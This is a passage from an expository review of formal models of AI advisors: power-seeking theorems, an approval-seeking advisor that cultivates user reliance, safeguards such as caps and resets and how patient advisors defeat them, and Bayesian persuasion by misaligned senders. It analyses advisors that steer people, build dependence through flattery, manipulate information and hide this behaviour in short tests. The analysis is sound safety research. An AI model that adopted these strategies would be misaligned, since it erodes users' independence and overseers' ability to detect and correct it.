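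For the purchasing agent, swapping L with r2 also worked, and raised the share from one half to two thirds. For an advisor, this swap works only if compliance is high enough. Take the six goals that assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three suppliers. Recommending the trial is optimal for four of them if the compliance rate is above 1/2, but for only three if it is below. The goal for which the best recommendation changes gives 10 to r2, 5 to L and 0 to r1. An advisor with this goal would like the company to sign with r2, but once the trial has begun, a director who refuses the next recommendation will sign with r1, the worst of the three. At low compliance it is therefore safer to recommend L, just as it was safer to recommend the doctor's usual treatment.

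Adding more options also makes little difference when the advisor is rarely followed. If the trial included ten suppliers instead of two, a direct agent would do best to start it for 91 percent of goals drawn from the uniform distribution, but an advisor with a compliance rate of 0.1 would do best to recommend it for only 54 percent. Thorstad's objection to reading such shares as forecasts applies here too.

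This assumes the advisor gets one attempt at each decision. If a refusal only postpones the decision, the advisor can ask again next quarter. With a compliance rate of 0.1 and independent decisions, the director has about a 65 percent chance of agreeing within ten quarters and is almost certain to agree eventually. A fully patient advisor can then bring about whichever contract it prefers, as the purchasing agent could, and the share of goals that favor the trial returns to two thirds. The match between option sets therefore fails because a refusal settles the decision on the director's default, not simply because the director can refuse.

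Oberman gives a general bound on how much small influences can add up. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an advisor with a fixed compliance rate ε can reduce the value of a person's best plan by at most ε/(1 − γ)². With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a compliance rate of only 0.05, the bound is 5 out of a possible 10. Actual losses could be far lower. A real director is also unlikely to make a fresh decision every quarter, since someone who has turned down the trial three times has probably made up their mind.

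### Where the result fails

If the director ignores the advisor completely, h is the same for every message. The messages are then what Turner and colleagues call equivalent actions, each as good as any other for every goal, so the advisor has no reason to seek influence through its advice. Turner's *lower stakes alignment scenario* describes a similar situation, in which an AI system operates in the unpopulated half of a universe and has no instrumental reason to seek power over the people in the other half.

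Turner's POWER measure reflects this loss of control poorly. The hub still has a POWER of 1/2 for an advisor that nobody listens to, because the company will end up with some supplier and that supplier will have some reward. Oberman objects that POWER doesn't distinguish control from luck, since a state that brings high rewards whatever the agent does also counts as powerful. Oberman instead measures how far the advisor's messages can shift the probabilities of what the person does and what happens next. In a single step, this shift is at most ε, and zero when the person ignores the advisor.

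The result can also fail when the advisor's messages are restricted. If the advisor cannot write "sign with r2", the hub is worth exactly r1, and recommending the trial is optimal for half of all goals at any compliance rate. If "start the trial" is the only opening message available, an advisor whose goal favors L does worse as the director becomes more compliant. Oberman gives a similar counterexample and therefore assumes that the advisor can recommend anything the person could do, including carrying on as they were. Under that assumption, extra compliance never hurts an advisor, because it can always recommend what the person was going to do anyway. The assumption seems realistic for a language model that can write any text.

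How people refuse advice also matters. In the model of Chen and colleagues, a person who rejects a piece of advice never takes the advised action, even if they would have taken it unprompted. Suppose a director would sign with L 90 percent of the time without advice but follows only half of the advisor's recommendations. Recommending L would then lower the chance of signing with L to 50 percent. An advisor that favors L would do better to say nothing, which the model's "defer" option allows.

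The preference for the trial also disappears if the advisor looks only one step ahead. It then compares the reward for L with the reward for being in the trial, regardless of where the trial leads. If the two rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each is higher half the time, so the advisor has no reason to prefer the state that leaves more options open. It still benefits from influencing the director. With uniform rewards, it gains an average of ε/6 by steering the company toward the better of the two next states.

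Finally, the result fails if the reward depends only on what the advisor writes, not on what happens in the world as a result. Such a reward could be for writing true sentences, or it could be a separate random value for every possible transcript of the advisor's writing. The advisor can write the same range of texts whatever the director does, so no state gives it more POWER than any other. This assumes that nothing in the world can stop the advisor from writing. If the director can cancel the service and the advisor's reward adds up over many messages, then even an advisor whose only goal is to write true sentences benefits from staying in service.

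### The director as a fixed rule

The main simplification in all these models is that the person follows a fixed response rule. The rule can be random, but Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the same advice is still best when an adversary decides how far the person follows each recommendation, as long as compliance never falls below ε. In both cases, the person learns nothing from the advice.

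Real readers often infer something from a recommendation and respond in a way that is neither compliance nor the default. Oberman gives the example of a driver who is told to make an unexpected turn, infers that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. The director could similarly take "start the trial" as a hint that L is in financial trouble, and respond by renegotiating with L. Since h allows for any response, it could include this one, but it would then depend on what the director believes about the advisor, including the advisor's motives, and those beliefs can change from one message to the next.

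The compliance rate can also change. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the advisor's average gain in the supplier example by about a quarter, from 0.099 to 0.124. The advisor cannot raise the rate if the director's response rule is fixed. But if messages could make the director more compliant, an advisor with almost any goal about the company's suppliers would have a reason to send them.

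## Advice that makes its reader rely on it more

The models so far kept the compliance rate fixed. Oberman lets it change, and gives the example of a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later the driver follows every turn and couldn't work out the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places, and no single piece of advice did any damage, but the driver's reliance has grown. Reliance here means a compliance rate that rises or falls with use.

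### How a message changes reliance

In Oberman's model, sending message m changes reliance by this rule:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η(m) × (1 − ε)

- ε is the driver's present reliance, here the share of turns on which they follow the assistant.
- δ (delta) is the rate of decay. If the assistant does nothing to keep the habit going, the driver drifts back toward their own routes.
- η(m) (eta) is how strongly the message builds reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η, and a plain answer may have an η of zero.
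- 1 − ε is the headroom, the share of turns that the driver still decides alone. Someone who already follows nine turns in ten has little independence left to lose.

Suppose the driver starts by following one turn in five, the decay rate δ is 0.05, and every message has an η of 0.1. After one round, reliance is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.27. It keeps rising toward η/(η + δ), here two thirds, where growth and decay balance. Without decay, it would approach 1.

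The state now includes the driver's reliance on the assistant as well as the car's position. A message recommends an action and also changes how likely the driver is to follow the next recommendation. The assistant can build reliance even by recommending a turn the driver was already about to take.

Oberman calls this the oracle's analogue of acquiring resources. An advisor can't own money, but a reliant reader is useful to it in much the same way. In the supplier example, if the compliance rate rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the advisor would gain nearly six times as much, on average, from giving its best advice. Reliance is better than money in one respect, because the advisor still has it after using it.

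The advisor's strategy resembles investment less than Oberman suggests. In the model, the advisor gives up some of the reader's immediate approval. The paper describes this as giving up present influence to gain future influence, but the rule doesn't require the advisor to have any present influence. A message with a positive η adds the most to reliance when the driver is following no advice, and each further message adds less, whereas money earning interest grows by more as the balance rises.

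### Measuring what the reader loses

Turner's POWER would measure the driver's loss, if any, by averaging over possible goals. Thorstad objected that the result depends too much on the choice of average. Oberman avoids averaging by using two measures, one for the human and one for the advisor.

The human's power is what they can guarantee whatever the advisor says. Take a utility u, meaning a reward function that expresses what a person wants. The human picks a plan, and the advisor then sends whatever messages are worst for that plan:

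W(x, ε) = max over the human's plans of [min over the advisor's messages of the expected discounted value of u]

Here x is the state of the world, and the calculation holds ε at its present level. Suppose that every day the driver can take the coast road, worth 1, or the highway, worth 0. Without advice, the driver would always take the coast road. If reliance is 0.3 and the advisor always recommends the highway, the driver takes the highway on three days in ten and so can guarantee only 0.7 a day. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total is 7 out of a possible 10.

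A different driver might prefer the highway, or want to alternate. Oberman calculates the guarantee separately for every possible utility and treats the whole list of guarantees as the human's power. A person is at least as powerful in one position as in another if the guarantee is at least as high for every utility. This comparison doesn't require assumptions about which utilities are likely, but it can't rank some positions against each other. For example, it can't rank a rich person who is housebound against a poor person who can travel, because each has an advantage that the other lacks. When a single number is needed, Oberman uses the guarantee for the utility that the person had at the start.

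The advisor's power is how much it can change what would have happened without it. Oberman compares two distributions of discounted time over states and actions, one with the advisor's messages and one without, and takes the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. This calculation does not use utility. The coast-road driver would never have been on the highway, and an advisor with a reliance of 0.3 can put them there 30 percent of the time, so its power is 0.3.

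The second measure counts harmful and helpful changes alike. Oberman accepts this because the purpose is to measure a threat, but it makes the number crude. Sending the driver to a slightly worse beach and sending them into a river could count as equally large changes.

The human's measure is also severe because it counts what the advisor could do, even if the advisor never does it. If an advisor always recommends the coast road, the driver gets the full value every day, but their guarantee is still only 0.7 because they couldn't fully resist if the advisor changed its recommendations. Oberman takes this idea from the republican tradition in political philosophy, particularly from Philip Pettit, who held that people are unfree if someone else merely could interfere with them at will. A reader who thinks that only actual interference matters will say that this driver has lost nothing. Both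 views are reasonable, but the results below mostly concern the guarantee.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) develops similar measures of human power, but for an AI system to try to increase. In Oberman's model, the advisor has some other objective, and human power falls as a side effect.

### Why more reliance means a lower guarantee

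Oberman proves that, for any utility, the human's guarantee never rises as reliance rises. The proof requires that the advisor can recommend anything the human could do, with the same results, a condition the paper calls *echo*.

Given echo, an advisor with more reliance can imitate one with less. For example, an advisor with a reliance of 0.6 can have exactly the effect of one with a reliance of 0.3. Half the time, it sends the message the other would have sent. The rest of the time, it recommends what the driver's own plan would have produced. For this it only has to recommend each road with the same probability that the driver would pick it, so it doesn't need to know which road the driver would pick on a particular trip. The stronger advisor can therefore do anything to the driver that the weaker one could, and the worst it can do is at least as bad.

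The same argument shows that the advisor's power never falls as reliance rises. Turner and colleagues had no formal account of when one party gains power at another's expense, but Oberman gives one for an advisor and its reader.

Both halves of the result can fail without echo. More reliance hurts an advisor that can't recommend what it wants, like the one that favored L but could write only "start the trial". More reliance can also increase what the human can guarantee, as when a lost driver has a device that can display only correct turn-by-turn routes, which the driver could never have found alone. Echo is a poor assumption for a narrow tool like this, whose few possible outputs someone has checked.

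### Answering or cultivating

So far the advisor has been able to gain from reliance without having any particular reason to build it. Oberman adds a reason by making the advisor's reward the approval that the user gives each message:

reward = q(m) + α × ε

The term q(m) is approval for the content of the message. The second term is extra approval that comes from reliance, at a rate α (alpha), assuming that a user who already defers to the advisor finds fewer faults in the same answer and rates it higher.

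Each round, the advisor can *answer* as helpfully as possible, which gets the highest q and builds no reliance. Or it can *cultivate* by sending a message that is engaging but slightly less useful, which lowers approval now by c and builds reliance at rate η. A navigation assistant might cultivate by giving one turn at a time and never showing the map. The driver would find this a little annoying, but would also learn less about the area.

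Oberman works through a case with α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and no decay. Starting from zero reliance, one cultivating message lowers approval by 0.1 in that round and raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. With a discount factor of γ, these gains total 0.01 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ). Cultivating increases total discounted approval if the gains exceed 0.1, which happens when γ is above 10/11, or about 0.909.

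As reliance grows, the headroom shrinks and each further message adds less, so at some point the advisor stops. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later rounds are worth 19, and a cultivating message brings in 0.19 × (1 − ε). This falls to 0.1, the cost, when reliance reaches about 0.47. Oberman proves that the best plan without decay is to do all the cultivating first and then answer forever, because reliance built early pays off over more rounds. The formulas give these results for more and less patient advisors:

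| Discount factor γ | Later approval from the first cultivating message | Number of cultivating messages | Final reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 64 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 229 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 9.99 | 459 | 0.99 |

The advisor has the same reward in every row. A developer who tested it in short conversations, where the future matters little, would see only helpful answers.

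The threshold also depends on how fast reliance grows and fades. If each message built reliance ten times as fast, cultivating would be worthwhile for any discount factor above 0.5. A decay rate of 5 percent per round raises the original threshold from 0.909 to about 0.952, so an advisor with a discount factor of 0.95 would never cultivate. At a decay rate of 10 percent or more, cultivating is not worthwhile however patient the advisor is, because the 0.01 of added reliance fades before it can make up for the 0.1 given up to gain it. Where cultivating is worthwhile despite decay, the advisor may have to keep cultivating. In one case that Oberman computed, with η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the best policy is to cultivate forever, and reliance settles at two thirds.

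Now suppose reliance returns to zero after a fixed number of rounds. With the original numbers and a discount factor of 0.95, a cultivating message at the start of a 15-round session brings in 0.097 over the other 14 rounds, just under its cost. In a 16-round session it brings in 0.102, just over its cost. The paper finds this threshold, but the advisor's behavior changes very little there. In a 16-round session, it cultivates once and reliance reaches 0.01. By the same calculation, it cultivates 12 times in a 30-round session and reliance reaches 0.11.

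### An advisor that only seeks approval

This reward doesn't depend on where the driver ends up. The advisor in the theorem has no goal about suppliers, sales or roads, and it builds reliance only because reliant users rate it more highly. The result therefore differs in kind from instrumental convergence, which concerns many goals at once. Oberman regards this as an advantage, because there is no need to argue about what most goals would favor if a single, narrow and realistic reward is enough to make an advisor build reliance.

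It also limits what the theorem shows about harm. In Oberman's numerical example, the human wants to do a hard task, and the answering and cultivating messages both push them toward an easy alternative. The approval reward doesn't explain that push, because the model also contains a message that recommends the hard task and earns exactly as much approval as the answer that recommends the easy one. An advisor that had built up a reliance of 0.47 could therefore recommend the hard task from then on without losing any approval. The reward does predict that the guarantee falls.

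An outcome-directed goal would supply the missing incentive. Suppose an advisor gets a reward of 1 each time the driver takes the highway. If it always recommends the highway, its average reward per day is ε, which is the same as the reliance term above with α = 1. Reliance is valuable to this advisor because complying means taking the highway, so the argument needs no assumption about how users give ratings. Losing a little approval would not reduce the advisor's reward either, unless the driver might delete the app. So the incentive to cultivate reliance is probably stronger for an advisor rewarded for what the driver does, although Oberman's theorem covers only the advisor that seeks approval.

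### What three safeguards limit

Oberman divides the human's loss into parts because different safeguards act on different parts. Suppose the director's company could expect a value of 20 when it first consulted the advisor. After several bad contracts, it could expect only 14 even if the advisor vanished. This loss of 6 is *displacement*, the harm from steering that has already happened. Because the director now relies on the advisor, the company can guarantee only 10 of the remaining 14, so the *channel* loss is 4. If the advisor's actual messages are better than the worst case and the company can expect 13, Oberman credits the advisor with 3. The total loss is 6 + 4 − 3 = 7.

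The first safeguard is a check at launch. Developers confirm that users start with little reliance on the advisor and that no single message can shift behavior by more than the current level of reliance, ε. Oberman shows that every message passes the second test, because ε is defined as the largest shift a message can cause. But the advisor can raise ε. In the table above, an advisor with a discount factor of 0.99 starts from a certified reliance of zero and ends at 0.90. Whatever limit is set on the loss, short of losing everything, a patient enough advisor can exceed it.

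The check fails here partly because of how Oberman defines it. If developers compared later messages with the level of reliance at launch, an advisor that used its new influence would eventually fail the check. But an advisor could still cultivate reliance undetected, because recommending what the driver was about to do anyway doesn't change what the driver does. To detect this, developers would have to measure reliance itself over time.

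The second safeguard is a cap on reliance that the conversation can't change. For example, the company could require the director to settle nine contracts in ten without consulting the advisor, which would keep ε at or below 0.1. Setting ε to the cap in the earlier bound, ε/(1 − γ)², then gives a limit on the channel loss. With a discount factor of 0.95, a cap of 0.1 gives a limit of 40, but the most anyone could lose is 20 anyway. The bound is useful only for caps below 1 − γ, or 0.05 here. In simple cases, the cap limits the loss much more than the bound suggests. With a cap of 0.1, the coast-road driver would lose at most 2 of the 20.

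A cap on reliance can't undo displacement. Suppose the advisor recommends an irrevocable and worthless contract at every opportunity, and the director follows 5 percent of its recommendations. After 50 opportunities, there is a 92 percent chance that the company has signed. A cap also leaves the advisor with a reason to cultivate reliance up to the limit. Oberman points out that the people who enforce the cap may be using the advisor themselves.

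The third safeguard is a reset that returns reliance to its starting level after a set number of rounds. If sessions are short enough, like the 15-round sessions above, the advisor has no reason to cultivate reliance. But a reset doesn't limit how much reliance can build up within a session and, like a cap, it can't cancel a signed contract. If each message had an η of 0.3, cultivating reliance would benefit the advisor even in a two-round session, and reliance could rise from 0 to 0.99 in 15 rounds.

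The model doesn't account for a practical difficulty with the reset. Oberman describes it as a memory wipe, but reliance is the human's habit, so deleting the assistant's record of past trips doesn't make the driver start checking the route again. To return ε to its old level, the driver would have to spend time without the assistant. A cap also blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset throws away context that makes an assistant useful.

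### Does reliance raise approval?

The advisor's incentive depends on α, the amount that reliance adds to approval. If α is zero, cultivating reliance is a pure loss. Oberman assumes that reliance raises approval, but the evidence for this is indirect. *Who's in Charge?* examined users' ratings of their conversations with the AI assistant Claude. Conversations that could have distorted users' beliefs, or in which users handed over value judgments or personal decisions, got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This fits the assumption, but the study could not show how the same users would have rated a different reply. When users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. In Oberman's model, approval never drops because advice turned out badly.

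The cost c may instead be too high. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 2,405 people read or discuss advice about personal conflicts. When replies took their side, participants rated them higher in quality, trusted the AI more, and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reported a 9 percent difference in quality ratings. If flattery is a way of cultivating reliance, it may lose the advisor no approval. It would then benefit the advisor in any session with a second round, so neither the discount factor nor the difference between 15 and 16 rounds would matter.

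Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a limit to this. Participants discussed policy or got feedback on emails with one of four versions of the same AI model. They found the version told to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But versions told to flatter did no better than the model's ordinary behavior, which was already fairly agreeable. A developer starting from an ordinary assistant might therefore find that extra flattery neither raises nor lowers immediate ratings. Neither team tested whether flattered users follow more of an assistant's later advice, which is what η measures.

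### What else the model leaves out

A single number for reliance leaves out differences that affect safety, such as where people rely on the assistant and whether they check its advice. The driver may follow the assistant without question in a strange city and ignore it near home. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) gives its simulated users three choices: work alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the answer and verify it. They learn how good the AI is only when they verify, and otherwise get a noisier and overly favorable impression. In Oberman's rule, the quality of the advice has no effect on reliance, so a driver sent the wrong way ten times follows the assistant as readily as before. Oberman chose this so that the guarantees would hold however bad the advice was, but it is too pessimistic as a prediction of how people behave when mistakes are easy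 to see.

Losing a skill can also make people rely on an AI more. Oberman's model leaves this out. The driver in the opening example can no longer reconstruct the route, but the driver's unaided ability never changes in the model. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person whose skill grows with practice and fades when they delegate tasks to an AI. The person delegates more whenever the AI does better than they do. In the long run, there are two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. With one choice of settings, in which the person and the AI both start with a skill of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, someone ends up with full skill if they delegate less than a third of their tasks and with none if they delegate more. A better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely. The AI in this model has no incentives,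 so removing an advisor's incentive to cultivate reliance wouldn't prevent the loss of skill.

There is some evidence of this from drivers. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* reports that people with stronger GPS habits had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way, and that a later follow-up suggested GPS use was the cause. The paper calls it unlikely that poor navigators simply use GPS more, because its heavier users didn't report a worse sense of direction. However, *How is GPS used?*, a review of the research, cites several studies in which people who depended more on GPS did report one, so it isn't settled which causes which. If skill does fade, a reset would leave the driver less reliant on the assistant but also less able to manage without it. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), another model of tool use, implies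 that lost competence can return only if people give up the tool before their skill has faded too far.

Oberman also leaves out changes in what people want. The driver's guarantee measures how well they can get to the coast road. If a year of recommendations leaves them preferring the highway, they will feel no loss, and one would show up in the model only if it kept using their original preference. An advisor that could change preferences could steer people without relying on them to follow instructions against their inclinations.

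Finally, the model leaves out the reader's own reasoning. It assumes that a driver who doesn't follow the assistant falls back on a plan that ignores what the assistant said. A driver who can also use the message as information can guarantee at least as much as one who can't, because they can still ignore it. Oberman proves that the two guarantees are equal when reliance is 0 or 1, but whether the better-informed driver's guarantee falls steadily between those values is an open question. Using the message also carries a risk, because a driver who treats an unexpected turn in the directions as a sign of traffic lets the assistant influence a route they chose themselves.

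## How far information alone can steer a reader who thinks for themselves

In the compliance models, people follow some share of an advisor's recommendations whether or not the advice makes sense. A careful director would instead consider what they can infer from a recommendation, given what the advisor knows and wants, and follow it only if it then looks like the best choice. Economists have found that an informed party can steer a reader like this further than one might expect.

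### A prosecutor and a judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) provides the standard model. A sender can find out something a receiver doesn't know, and chooses a rule for what to report in each case. The receiver knows the rule, sees the report, revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) and does whatever now looks best. The sender can't pay the receiver or change what the receiver gains from each choice, so the sender can influence the receiver only through information.

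In the main example of "Bayesian Persuasion", a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must by law report the results in full. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30 percent of cases.

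The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the reports come out like this:

| Report | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" | 30 | 30 |
| "Innocent" | 0 | 40 |

After a "guilty" report, the chance of guilt is exactly one half, so the judge convicts. The prosecutor wins 60 cases out of 100, even though the judge knows that only 30 defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

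The judge is reasoning correctly. Without evidence, the judge acquits all 100 defendants and is right about the 70 innocent ones. With the prosecutor's evidence, the judge is still right about 70, made up of 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones. The prosecutor has raised the number of convictions from zero to 60 and left the judge no worse off on average. But an honest investigation would have made all 100 verdicts correct, so the judge gets none of the benefit that the evidence could have brought. The prosecutor's evidence also sends 30 innocent defendants to prison, whereas without it 30 guilty ones would have gone free. Lauwers and Van Cayseele (2018), in *Who is afraid of Bayesian persuasion?*, point out that these innocent defendants are harmed but don't appear in the model.

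Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the only limit Bayes' rule puts on the sender is that the receiver's beliefs after the report must average out to the belief they started with. Here the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and at 0 in the rest, which averages 0.3. The prosecutor therefore can't win more than 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent, of cases. Against a judge who convicts only at 90 percent certainty, the limit is 0.3/0.9, or one third, slightly more than the 30 percent the prosecutor would win if the truth were fully revealed. Robertson finds that the prosecutor gains even when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, unless the prosecutor underestimates that aversion. For example, the original investigation would never persuade the judge who requires 90 percent certainty, because it raises the probability of guilt to only 0.5.

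The same arithmetic applies to the director's computing budget. Suppose a larger budget is the right choice in 30 quarters out of 100, and the director approves one whenever the odds are at least even. An advisor that wants more computing, and can tell which quarters those are, can get it in 60 of the 100. The director still decides correctly as often as they would without an advisor. This calculation covers only the current decision. If the extra computing gives the advisor more influence later, a director who foresaw this would demand better odds.

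*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a person who guesses the answers to several yes-or-no questions, advised by an AI system whose goal is to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. If the answers are independent, the person, like the judge, does no better than without the AI. If the answers are related, advice about one question also carries information about others, and the person may gain. Even then, the way of advising that gets the AI the most "yes" guesses can close at most half the gap between the person's unaided score and a perfect one.

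### When the advisor can say anything

The prosecutor wins 60 cases only because the report has to follow the chosen investigation. A prosecutor who could say anything would say "guilty" every time. Dughmi and Xu (2016) observe in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* that a judge who knew this would ignore the word and acquit everyone.

Economists call messages *cheap talk* when sending them has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, the receiver can't verify them, and they follow no rule fixed in advance. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such messages can convey when the sender's interests differ somewhat from the receiver's.

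Suppose the right computing budget is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, and the advisor always wants $10,000 more than the right amount. The director can't believe an exact figure from the advisor. If the director did, the advisor would add $10,000 to the right amount. A director who expected this would subtract $10,000, so the advisor would add $20,000, and so on.

A vague message can still be credible. Suppose the advisor says "low" when the right amount is below $30,000 and "high" when it is above. The director then chooses the middle of the range, $15,000 or $65,000. When the right amount is exactly $30,000, the advisor wants $40,000, which is equally far from both. Below $30,000 it prefers the director to choose $15,000, and above $30,000 it prefers $65,000, so it has no reason to lie. If the advisor wanted only $5,000 too much, it could credibly distinguish three levels.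 If it wanted $25,000 too much or more, nothing it said would be credible.

Sobel and Crawford show that, under standard assumptions, the sender always ends up reporting only which range the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better when the two parties' preferences are more alike. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything, while one with directly opposed interests can do no better than send noise.

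Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can choose and announce a binding rule gains at least as much as with any other way of communicating. A misaligned advisor that can't bind itself to a rule therefore has no more influence than one that can. In both models, the prosecutor can get a conviction at most 60 percent of the time from a judge who reasons correctly and understands the prosecutor's position.

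### A fixed rule that readers do not know

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) compare an AI advisor to a sender with a binding rule. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, they treat fixing a language model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and deploying it as a commitment to a way of conversing. They also assume that the user knows each available model's way of conversing, whereas a real director has only the advisor's past answers, some published test results and its reputation.

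The cheap talk model doesn't fit AI advisors much better. Its reader has no announced rule to go by, but can work out how the sender will behave from the sender's known aims. An AI advisor's readers may not know its aims. In both models, the reader is right about how messages relate to facts, but an AI advisor's reader could be wrong about this.

Dughmi and Xu note that repeated dealings can produce something like commitment, because a sender who lies loses credibility later. This works only if the reader eventually finds out whether the advice was good, and only for the kinds of decision the advisor has already advised on. An advisor could follow a fixed rule of being accurate about small contracts and favoring supplier L on large ones, and a hundred small contracts would not reveal the bias on large ones.

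Evidence that the reader can check helps more directly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum with cheap talk at one end and, at the other, models in which senders can withhold facts but can't lie. An advisor that points the director to a supplier's audited accounts is closer to the can't-lie end than one that only says the supplier is sound.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) connects binding rules and cheap talk in one model. The sender announces a rule, but the report follows it only with some probability, called credibility. Otherwise, the sender secretly chooses the message. In the judge example, this means some "guilty" reports are fake. Even if the official investigation always finds the truth, a credibility of 1/2 would produce false "guilty" reports for 35 of the 70 innocent defendants. These would outnumber the 30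 true reports, so the judge would acquit everyone. At a credibility of 4/7, or about 57 percent, the false reports fall to 30. From there up, the prosecutor can win the full 60 cases, so a small loss of credibility can eliminate the sender's influence.

The reader can also gain from a less credible sender. In an example from the paper, a national leader uses a central bank's report to encourage a firm to invest. If the bank is fully credible, the leader commissions a vague report that leaves the firm's expected profit at 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank's credibility is 2/3, the firm knows this and would discount a vague report, so the leader commissions a fully revealing one, which raises the firm's expected profit to 1/3.

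### Advice given again and again

An advisor usually gives more than one piece of advice. *Sequential Information Design* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends persuasion to a series of decisions with a model called a *Markov persuasion process*, a Markov decision process in which the sender can recommend actions but can't take them. At each step a new receiver arrives, who knows the current state and the odds of what the sender might observe. The sender announces a rule for making recommendations, privately observes a fact and recommends an action. The receiver follows the recommendation only if it is best for them at that step, and then leaves. The action helps determine the next state, and the sender cares about its total payoff over all steps.

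If the company appoints a new director every quarter, and each cares only about their own quarter, the advisor faces something close to an ordinary MDP. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows how to write this kind of problem as an MDP whose "actions" are the recommendation rules that a director would willingly follow. An advisor with a long-term goal can therefore still look for states that leave it more options, but it can reach a state only if its information can persuade each director that the actions leading there are best for their own quarter.

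Each director does at least as well in their own quarter as they would have by ignoring the advisor, but following the advice can leave their successors worse off. For example, the advisor might persuade one director to dismiss an analyst who costs more than they bring in that quarter. The next director then has nobody to check the advisor's figures.

A director who stays and plans ahead is harder to steer. Gan and colleagues give an example in which the receiver starts in a place where the best choice depends on information that only the sender has. The receiver can move from there to a second place, then either continue to the destination the sender wants or return to the start. Good information at the start attracts a short-sighted receiver, who then continues to the destination, and the sender's total reward is 6. A far-sighted receiver keeps returning for more good information and never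 reaches the destination, so the sender's total reward is 4/3.

The sender can respond by giving worse advice at the start, naming the better action one time in ten and picking at random otherwise, so that returning is no longer worthwhile. Or it can keep telling the truth but threaten to stop advising for good if the receiver doesn't go on to the destination. The threat works better for the sender in this example. Planning ahead protects the receiver from one kind of steering but exposes them to another. Someone who expects useful advice later has something to lose by refusing now, and a driver who could no longer find the way alone would have even more to lose.

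Gan and colleagues also found that if a sender's advice to a far-sighted receiver can depend only on the present state, no efficient method can reliably come close to the best rule for giving it, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. But Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs*, show that this difficulty largely disappears if the sender can also take the past into account.

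An advisor can gain by taking a person's past into account when deciding what to tell them. In one example, a ride-sharing platform wants drivers to go to a distant airport. A driver who arrives with a paying passenger has already earned something, while one who arrives empty has made a sacrifice. If the platform treats them alike once they arrive, its best expected reward is 25. If it gives the driver who came empty more useful advice on arrival, it can persuade drivers to make the empty trip, and its reward rises to 30.

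The sender can do this by tracking one number instead of the whole history. That number is the minimum future reward it promises the receiver can expect from following its advice. Bernasconi and colleagues call a rule honest if it keeps these promises, and prove that an honest rule of this kind can always earn the sender as much as any rule that uses the full history. Honesty here concerns only the receiver's reward, so the platform can keep every promise to its drivers and still hide information about demand to send them where it wants.

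All these senders know the relevant probabilities, and a sender that is still learning them can't offer the same protection. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2022), in a separate paper also titled *Sequential Information Design*, prove that no learning method can reliably make every round's advice worth following in their setting. But they give methods with which the receiver's average loss from following the advice shrinks toward zero over many rounds.

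### What removes the limits

The judge is no worse off on average because they know how the prosecutor produces the reports, start from the correct figure of 30 percent, and reason correctly from both. The table shows what the prosecutor can achieve when one of these conditions fails.

| The judge's situation | Convictions per 100 cases | Correct verdicts per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 60 | 70 |
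| Decides one case in five without thinking, and the prosecutor knows which | 68 | 62 |
| Believes that 40 percent of defendants are guilty | 77 | 53 |
| Ignores the 30 percent figure and starts from even odds | 100 | 30 |
| Takes the prosecutor for an impartial expert | 100 | 30 |

Wrong beliefs about the sender's aims do as much damage as anything in the table. If a judge thinks the reports are impartial, they will convict on every "guilty" report, so the prosecutor can report "guilty" every time. A judge who is unsure whether the prosecutor is honest or always reports "guilty" will still convict on that report if they put the chance of honesty at 4/7 or more.

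If exactly 4/7 of prosecutors are honest, this judge is right in every case with those and in 30 percent of cases with the others, which averages 70 percent. Well-judged trust still does no harm on average, but that average covers many prosecutors. A company that consults one AI advisor for years gets only one kind, honest or not, and thousands of companies using the same model all get the same kind.

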